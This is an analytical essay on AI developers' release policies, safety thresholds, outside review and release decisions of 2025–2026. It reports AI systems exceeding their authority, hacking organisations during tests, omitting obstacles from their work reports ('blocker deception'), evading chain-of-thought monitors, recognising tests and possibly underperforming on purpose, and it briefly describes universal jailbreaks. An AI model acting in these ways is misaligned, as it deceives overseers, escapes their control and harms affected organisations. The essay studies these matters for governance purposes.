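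OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee may also review its decisions, but under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. All of these reviewers are inside the company, except perhaps some board members.

OpenAI has supported moves towards outside review. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four California bills on the company's behalf. One would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. An outside assessor could review a safety case well only with access to the model and to the developer's list of defeaters, including any the developer considers settled.

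Reviewers also need to know what would make them reject a case. In the hacking example, the developer could agree before testing that the case fails if any of these things happens:

- the specially trained copy breaks into more than 5 of 50 new networks
- novices with the outside testers' software do significantly better than novices without the model
- a defeater that could overturn the main claim has no answer by the decision date
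- the planned release gives the model more tools or more time than the tests did

Some of these conditions are thresholds, so a developer can use both methods together. The safety case gives the reasons for setting the limit at 5, and the limit makes it harder for the authors to call a bad result acceptable afterwards. Reviewers should still be free to reject a case that meets every condition, because someone may find a problem nobody foresaw.

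A developer can also test its reviewers by planting 20 serious flaws in old safety cases and mixing these with real cases, so that the reviewers don't know which is which. If they find 14 of the flaws, they may miss roughly 30% of similar flaws in real cases. If they approve every flawed case, their approval of the next model is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

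## The release rules AI developers have written

Developers' published release policies are supposed to set release conditions before anyone knows how the next model will perform. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name some dangerous capabilities, set levels that call for stronger safeguards, and describe how they will respond. They describe the dangers fairly precisely but are vaguer about how they will measure them. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the right to do less if their rivals do less.

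### The rules as they stand

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is still in version 2, from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way, but OpenAI had apparently not published one by late November.

| Part of the rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
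|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI able to sabotage high-stakes work, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Indicators | Not fixed in advance | Tests combined with expert judgement |
| Safety margin | No longer stated | In practice, acts when it can't rule out a crossing |
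| Action | Safeguards it plans for itself, plus stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can object | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff and outside reviewers, mostly without a veto | Safety Advisory Group, which leaders can overrule, and a board committee |
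| Exceptions | The board can change the policy, with notice as late as the day the change takes effect | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the same if-then pattern. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its early-warning tests have an explicit safety margin, so a model should reach their alert thresholds before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

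Some of Anthropic's definitions are very specific. A model crosses the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A well-resourced team has something like millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so small improvements from one model to the next still add up towards the threshold.

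But Anthropic doesn't name the test that would show whether a model had crossed this threshold. It says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will count. It also has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, although OpenAI does.

### What counts as doubling

There are two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic gives its most exact definition. The rate of progress must double, which Anthropic takes to mean that one year brings as much progress as would normally take two.

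In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years bring a gain of 9² = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. A reader who took doubling to mean an 18-fold gain would set the bar much too low, because

ln 18 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.3,

so an 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

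The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not count. It reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, the trend might continue. The choice is coherent, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

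The rest of the definition leaves more to judgement. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and think the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Allowing for expectations is sensible because, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. On 10 November Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

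Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, though, and they had trouble even with past data. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. With the ninefold baseline, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, against a threshold of 81. "Less than 2" was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the result was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

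Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions from a related METR study made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public must still rely on Anthropic to decide when its own threshold applies.

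### From a sixfold buffer to "sufficiently far"

Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tests were supposed to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a model passes with that buffer and the developer tests again once effective compute has grown fourfold, the next test will come before the model's successors can reach the dangerous level.

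In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy such a model with its existing safeguards but required stronger ones to deploy a model beyond the threshold. The phrase "sufficiently far" doesn't specify a distance, so a reviewer could accept a threefold buffer, and a model could then cross the threshold before the next test.

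Anthropic dropped the number because it considered the science of testing too immature to support it. It had also failed to follow its own rule. In a review of the rule's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, that it had finished one round of testing three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The new policy removed the buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

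This looks a little like NASA redefining a cracked turbine blade as a maintenance problem, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and reasonably argued that the three-month interval led to rushed tests. A rule that makes testing worse should change. However, developers usually discover a rule's flaws when it starts to constrain them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

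"Sufficiently far" was vague, but it required the people who wanted to release a model to show that it was far enough from the threshold or else strengthen the safeguards. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later it published a new policy. In the current version, Anthropic considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that a model or the pace of progress qualifies, so unresolved doubt no longer triggers anything by itself.

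In August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The rewritten policy, version 3.0, ended that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent.

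The policy now lists separately what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. These steps are useful, but a developer could complete them all and still fall short of the recommended standard. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

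Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It stems from developers' lack of trust in one another, which can also make two rivals launch when both would rather wait.

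Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines by the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protection.

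Neither situation seems likely. If Anthropic has four serious competitors and thinks each has an independent 10% chance of catching up soon, the probability that none will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is hardly clear evidence. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards is more probable, and the policy contains no promise to delay in that case. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

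It is also unclear whether the November announcement triggers these promises. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its expected pace of progress. But the promises depend on Anthropic having, or being about to have, a highly capable model. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. It told the regulator that it was still evaluating the implications.

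A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other developers, it could have said so from the start. This seems right as a reading of the old text. The criticism doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about rivals, but Anthropic could have made that argument just as well in 2023, when it made the pledge.

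Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, Amodei replied with his own list of costly decisions, such as delaying the release of Claude Mythos, filtering biological content very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence that it will keep commitments made in advance, since a company that decides well case by case could still decide badly when the pressure is greatest.

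Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it put off training its next model in November. But rivals and regulators can't base plans on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its own exception for competition ten months before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that, under the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

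The clause has some features of a good waiver, particularly the public announcement. But it has no expiry date, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Being "more protective" than a careless rival is also a weak requirement. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective, although its model would answer nine times as many dangerous requests as before.

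The condition on overall risk might prevent this, unless OpenAI argued that criminals could already use the rival's model. As with releases, that argument holds only if the two models are about equally capable, and each developer that uses it gives the next developer another model to cite.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it took misaligned models inside the company more seriously. The article's main complaint was that OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be that safeguards worked, which made the policy a weak commitment. The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk has the same problem as "sufficiently far". A developer can satisfy it with strong or weak evidence, and outsiders may not learn which.

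OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. A developer that runs such monitoring while a rival does not is at a disadvantage, so the pressure to use the clause will probably grow as safeguards get more expensive.

### Who can object at Anthropic

Anthropic explains its decisions in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it too. This safeguard is sensible because the argument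 is tempting and easy to reuse.

Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions, although the trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may appear 37 days after the board receives the report, and the chief executive will have approved it by then. Anthropic wants reviews to happen earlier and may eventually require this.

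Anthropic's employees may be a stronger check. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to someone who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises that about once a year an outside reviewer will check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The reports resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, such as that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of the four arguments for that claim is the argument from recent success, which relies on the company's experience with its earlier models. But the report also has sections on its limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Most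 of the claims depend on phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", so a reader can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to get before Anthropic rejected one.

Anthropic is more specific in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' findings on its biological weapons safeguards. The goal had a date and a clear comparison, which is more than most of the policy's thresholds have, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

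### Scoring twelve developers

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve developers' policies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

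The researchers also worked out what a developer would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, presumably because developers can copy audits and risk officers from other industries, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to measure some AI risks. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as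 a pause. The researchers concluded that the policies work better for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

They acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgement and reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and that a developer may do more or less than it commits to in writing. The benchmark comes largely from earlier work by one of the paper's authors, so a low score partly means that a developer disagrees with SaferAI about what a policy should contain.

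The combined figure is probably too high as well. If all twelve developers deserved 20% on every criterion, and the scorers' errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the twelve scores on each criterion would average about 36%. Scoring errors of this size might explain much of the 39% for analysing risks, but they wouldn't explain a figure as high as 75% for governance.

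Anthropic's 34% score was for a policy that it replaced two months later. The new policy might score higher on reporting and outside review but lower on commitments to pause, so the old score is not a reliable measure of the current policy.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets risk-management requirements. Under the code, a developer must define beforehand what would make each systemic risk acceptable, allow for a safety margin, and go ahead only if its assessment meets those criteria. The developer chooses the criteria and must justify them, so two signatories could accept quite different amounts of risk.

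OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the code, includes risk tiers for four dangers, including harmful manipulation, in its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it thought such risks did not fit that policy's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI had previously used the label "Critical" for a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI may have restored the category because of the code.

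The law may not cover everything in the voluntary policies, however. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond current legal requirements, and that the newer document applies only the relevant parts of it. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and sets no binding rules for models used inside the company. A developer may therefore be able to abandon its most demanding promises without breaking any law.

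The European Commission can fine developers that don't meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. It can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, though SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is unclear. If a delay cost a developer $10 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of less than two and a half hours of delay. Penalising developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. A promise to "consider appropriate measures", for example, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to hold back any model that passes 50 of 100 hacking tasks.

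## How AI developers have decided in 2025 and 2026

Written thresholds determined only some of the best-documented release decisions of 2025 and 2026. They mattered most in deciding which safeguards a model needed. When Anthropic or OpenAI held a model back, no published threshold covered the company's reasons.

| Decision | Indicator | Written threshold | Action | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
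| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests of help with weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Release with stronger safeguards | The threshold |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | Hacking ability | None for hacking | General release held for four months | Discretion |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Tests and expert assessments of hacking ability | Critical level for cybersecurity | Restricted release | The threshold, probably helped by an incident |
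| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Pace of AI research | Doubling of the rate of progress | Release | Judgement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of whether it kept to its authority | None | Held, then scrapped | Discretion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Tests of ability and behaviour | Critical for cybersecurity, High in two other areas | Release with stronger safeguards | Thresholds for the safeguards, discretion for the release |
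| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Progress on security and alignment | None published | Training put off by at least six weeks | Discretion |
| Other new Anthropic models, November 2026 | Quality of the filters against misuse | None published | General release paused | Discretion |

Most of these accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in describing their holds as principled and their releases as careful. The table also doesn't show how often developers hold models back, because it leans towards holds, which make news, while undisputed releases leave little record. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the company wanted to wait.

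### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those on any of its earlier models. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

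This is the clearest case of a written rule deciding the outcome. The "sufficiently far" rule then in force required action if there was doubt, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic had also started preparing its ASL-3 safeguards in advance. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for them and said its teams were already building the deployment safeguards. This let it respond to an uncertain result seven months later by switching them on. Without such preparation, a developer would have had to either delay release for a long time or waive the requirement for safeguards.

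Anthropic bases its safeguards on how it expects attackers to work. In one description of the safeguards, it expects people trying to build such weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers, and each request independently has a 90% chance of getting through. The chance that all 40 get through at the first attempt is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. With a universal jailbreak, nearly all 40 would get through. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort harmful requests from harmless ones, to block requests in real time. It uses more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards.

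The burden of Anthropic's biological safeguards fell mostly on legitimate users. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that the safeguards were strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes used this to win customers. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If so, the safeguards have had some benefit, though outsiders can't check how serious the attempts were.

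### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, so the company seems to have delayed the release at its own discretion.

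Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October the company was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But holding Mythos back gave defenders about four months to find and fix flaws before the public got the model. The wait itself reduced the risk, which is a good reason for a hold.

Constantin reports that Amodei described the hold in a reply to a critic, as one of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. A chief executive defending the company's record will naturally leave out the times it decided the other way.

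### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It strengthened its protections, delayed the launch to add safety tests, and in September gave the model's most advanced hacking functions only to a group of testers. OpenAI presumably lost some business from security firms outside that group.

As with Opus 4, the developer acted before it was sure which level the model had reached. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was at the Critical level, its staff could have kept using the model under the old safeguards.

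But the July break-in at Hugging Face had probably made the Critical level harder to rule out. The OpenAI model responsible used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as KTVU reports. Exploiting unknown flaws is a large part of what the Critical level describes, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue a few weeks later that its strongest model couldn't do this. The threshold and the break-in both favoured caution, so nobody can say whether OpenAI would have reached the same finding without the break-in.

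A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. As well as hacking ability, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding, and whether it leaves a honeypot (a deliberately vulnerable decoy) alone when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also evaluated the model's alignment. But OpenAI's thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all concern what a model can do, and none of them limits how often it may ignore a restriction or mislead a user.

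### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

No capability threshold required the hold, and outsiders don't know where OpenAI set its bar or how far short the model fell. A narrow miss would make the hold more impressive, because people often approve results that are nearly good enough. Most of Liang's students did so even when the rule required them to stop.

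Public pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. On the day of the decision, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. Releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority would have been especially badly timed that week. Still, OpenAI gave a reason specific to the model's behaviour, and it could have said nothing about a product it had not yet launched.

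The hold cost OpenAI 50 days without an upgrade to its best model, during a close contest with Anthropic for business customers.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had earlier paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI had also said it was using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Cutting off internet access removes one way for a model to reach outside systems, but it doesn't make the model more likely to stay within the limits of its authority once customers connect it to their own systems.

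Whether the model's behaviour improved is less clear. According to the system card's highlights, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this kind of problem "blocker deception" and has a section on it. One of OpenAI's two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra was how it reported its work to users. On a closely related measure, the model OpenAI released was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September. It may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but this comparison can't show that.

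The omissions matter more because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the model for customers' "hardest projects", where they will find it hardest to check the work themselves.

thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. A simple example supports this. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it misbehaves in 2% of all test runs. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise one is 2%/0.8, or 2.5%. If it recognises 40%, the rate is 2%/0.6, or about 3.3%. An unchanged score could therefore conceal a third more misbehaviour. OpenAI did find more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, though nobody has shown that the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

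OpenAI also reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The model was easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse. The company deserves credit for publishing these results, which it could have left out more easily than a test score everyone expects.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, and it was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. These findings didn't stop the release, because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at those levels, and the company said it had applied its strongest yet. OpenAI used its discretion to decide that the model now behaved well enough, after stopping GPT-6.1 Astra over that question.

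### When tests can no longer rule a threshold out

A developer can rule out a dangerous ability in a system card by showing that the model fails at something easier. If a model can't complete short research tasks that a junior engineer could, it can't replace a company's researchers. Once the model passes nearly all the tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument. But passing them doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, because researchers also have to choose good questions and notice when an approach is failing. The developer then has to rely on the judgment of staff who work with the model, and on estimates of how fast the company's research is going.

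Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its August risk report had estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that would cross its research threshold. METR calculated the factor as 1.97, just below the threshold.

The estimate is too close to 2 to rule out that the threshold was crossed. If its standard error were 0.2, and all true values were equally likely beforehand, there would be about a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Under the old "sufficiently far" rule, this doubt would have been a reason for stronger safeguards, but under the current policy Anthropic could release Opus 5.5 without resolving it.

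Staff judgement is useful because people who work with a model every day see it fail in ways that no test covers. But it is hard to get from their experience to the rate of progress. Suppose they correctly report that AI has doubled their speed at coding, which used to take half their time. Their work as a whole then goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33

times as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI may not have increased. If progress rises only with the square root of the work people do, it speeds up by a factor of √1.33, or about 1.15. People could therefore truthfully say that AI had doubled their coding speed when it had raised the rate of progress by only 15%. They could also underestimate its effect, for example if it let them try ideas they would never have had time for.

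Staff can all agree about a model and still be wrong, because they hear the same arguments at work and many presumably own shares in the company. If all 20 people in a survey think a model can't replace them, then with 95% confidence no more than about 14% of similar staff would disagree, but that doesn't show the majority is right. A developer could make such a survey more like a threshold by fixing the questions and the cut-off before anyone has used the model, and by letting people answer anonymously.

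An outside reviewer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. METR's view depends partly on what staff told it, and tests already measure well-specified tasks better than other parts of research.

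OpenAI's biological tests also left room for judgement. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on tests for the High level and slightly better on tests for the Critical level. The lower scores could be due to chance or to the model deliberately underperforming. OpenAI classified the model as High. Thezvi doubts that it deserved the Critical label but isn't confident.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

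On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down, but news reports disagreed about what it had delayed. The Associated Press mentions only training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. The passages that Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay, together with other reports, show that there were three separate delays:

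- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it may extend
- it paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse, with no end date reported
- it delayed full use of one model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring

The six-week delay therefore applies to training, though the pause on releases may last as long or longer. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also distinguishes training from releases, and adds that smaller-scale research inside the company will continue.

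The pause on releases comes closest to a threshold decision. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That implies an indicator and some cut-off. But without a published standard, when releases resume, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic improved the classifiers or relaxed the standard.

The training delay has even less connection to a published rule. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no security or safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He said Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training. The company's written policy promises a delay in two situations, and neither seems to have applied.

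### Pressure, and a date nobody can check

Anthropic was under considerable pressure at the time. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours also circulated that the company had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think they are probably exaggerated.

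The dates suggest that none of this caused the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, more than three weeks before the protest, already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Earlier criticism may still have contributed to the decision, and the pressure could explain why Amodei emphasized the delay so much in November.

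The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because companies can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. But Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic itself set the plan, changed it and will decide in January whether it has done enough. Embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with roughly an employee's access, could check the dates, and Anthropic already has some, including METR.

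### How much the delay costs and achieves

Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining substantial. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, however, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the setback.

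Both could be right, because Amodei was describing a commercial cost and Lifland a change in the pace of AI. Postponing dangerous models would not be enough to justify the delay, so its main benefit would have to come from what Anthropic does with the time. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is moving over 100 more employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. Neither number measures how much harder it has become to steal a model. Anthropic could provide a more direct measure by hiring outsiders to try to steal one before and after the work.

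Amodei also hopes to influence other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. If a public delay makes rivals more willing to wait, it could be worth much more than two or three days. Rivals had had little time to respond by the end of November, so there is no evidence yet that a delay has influenced them.

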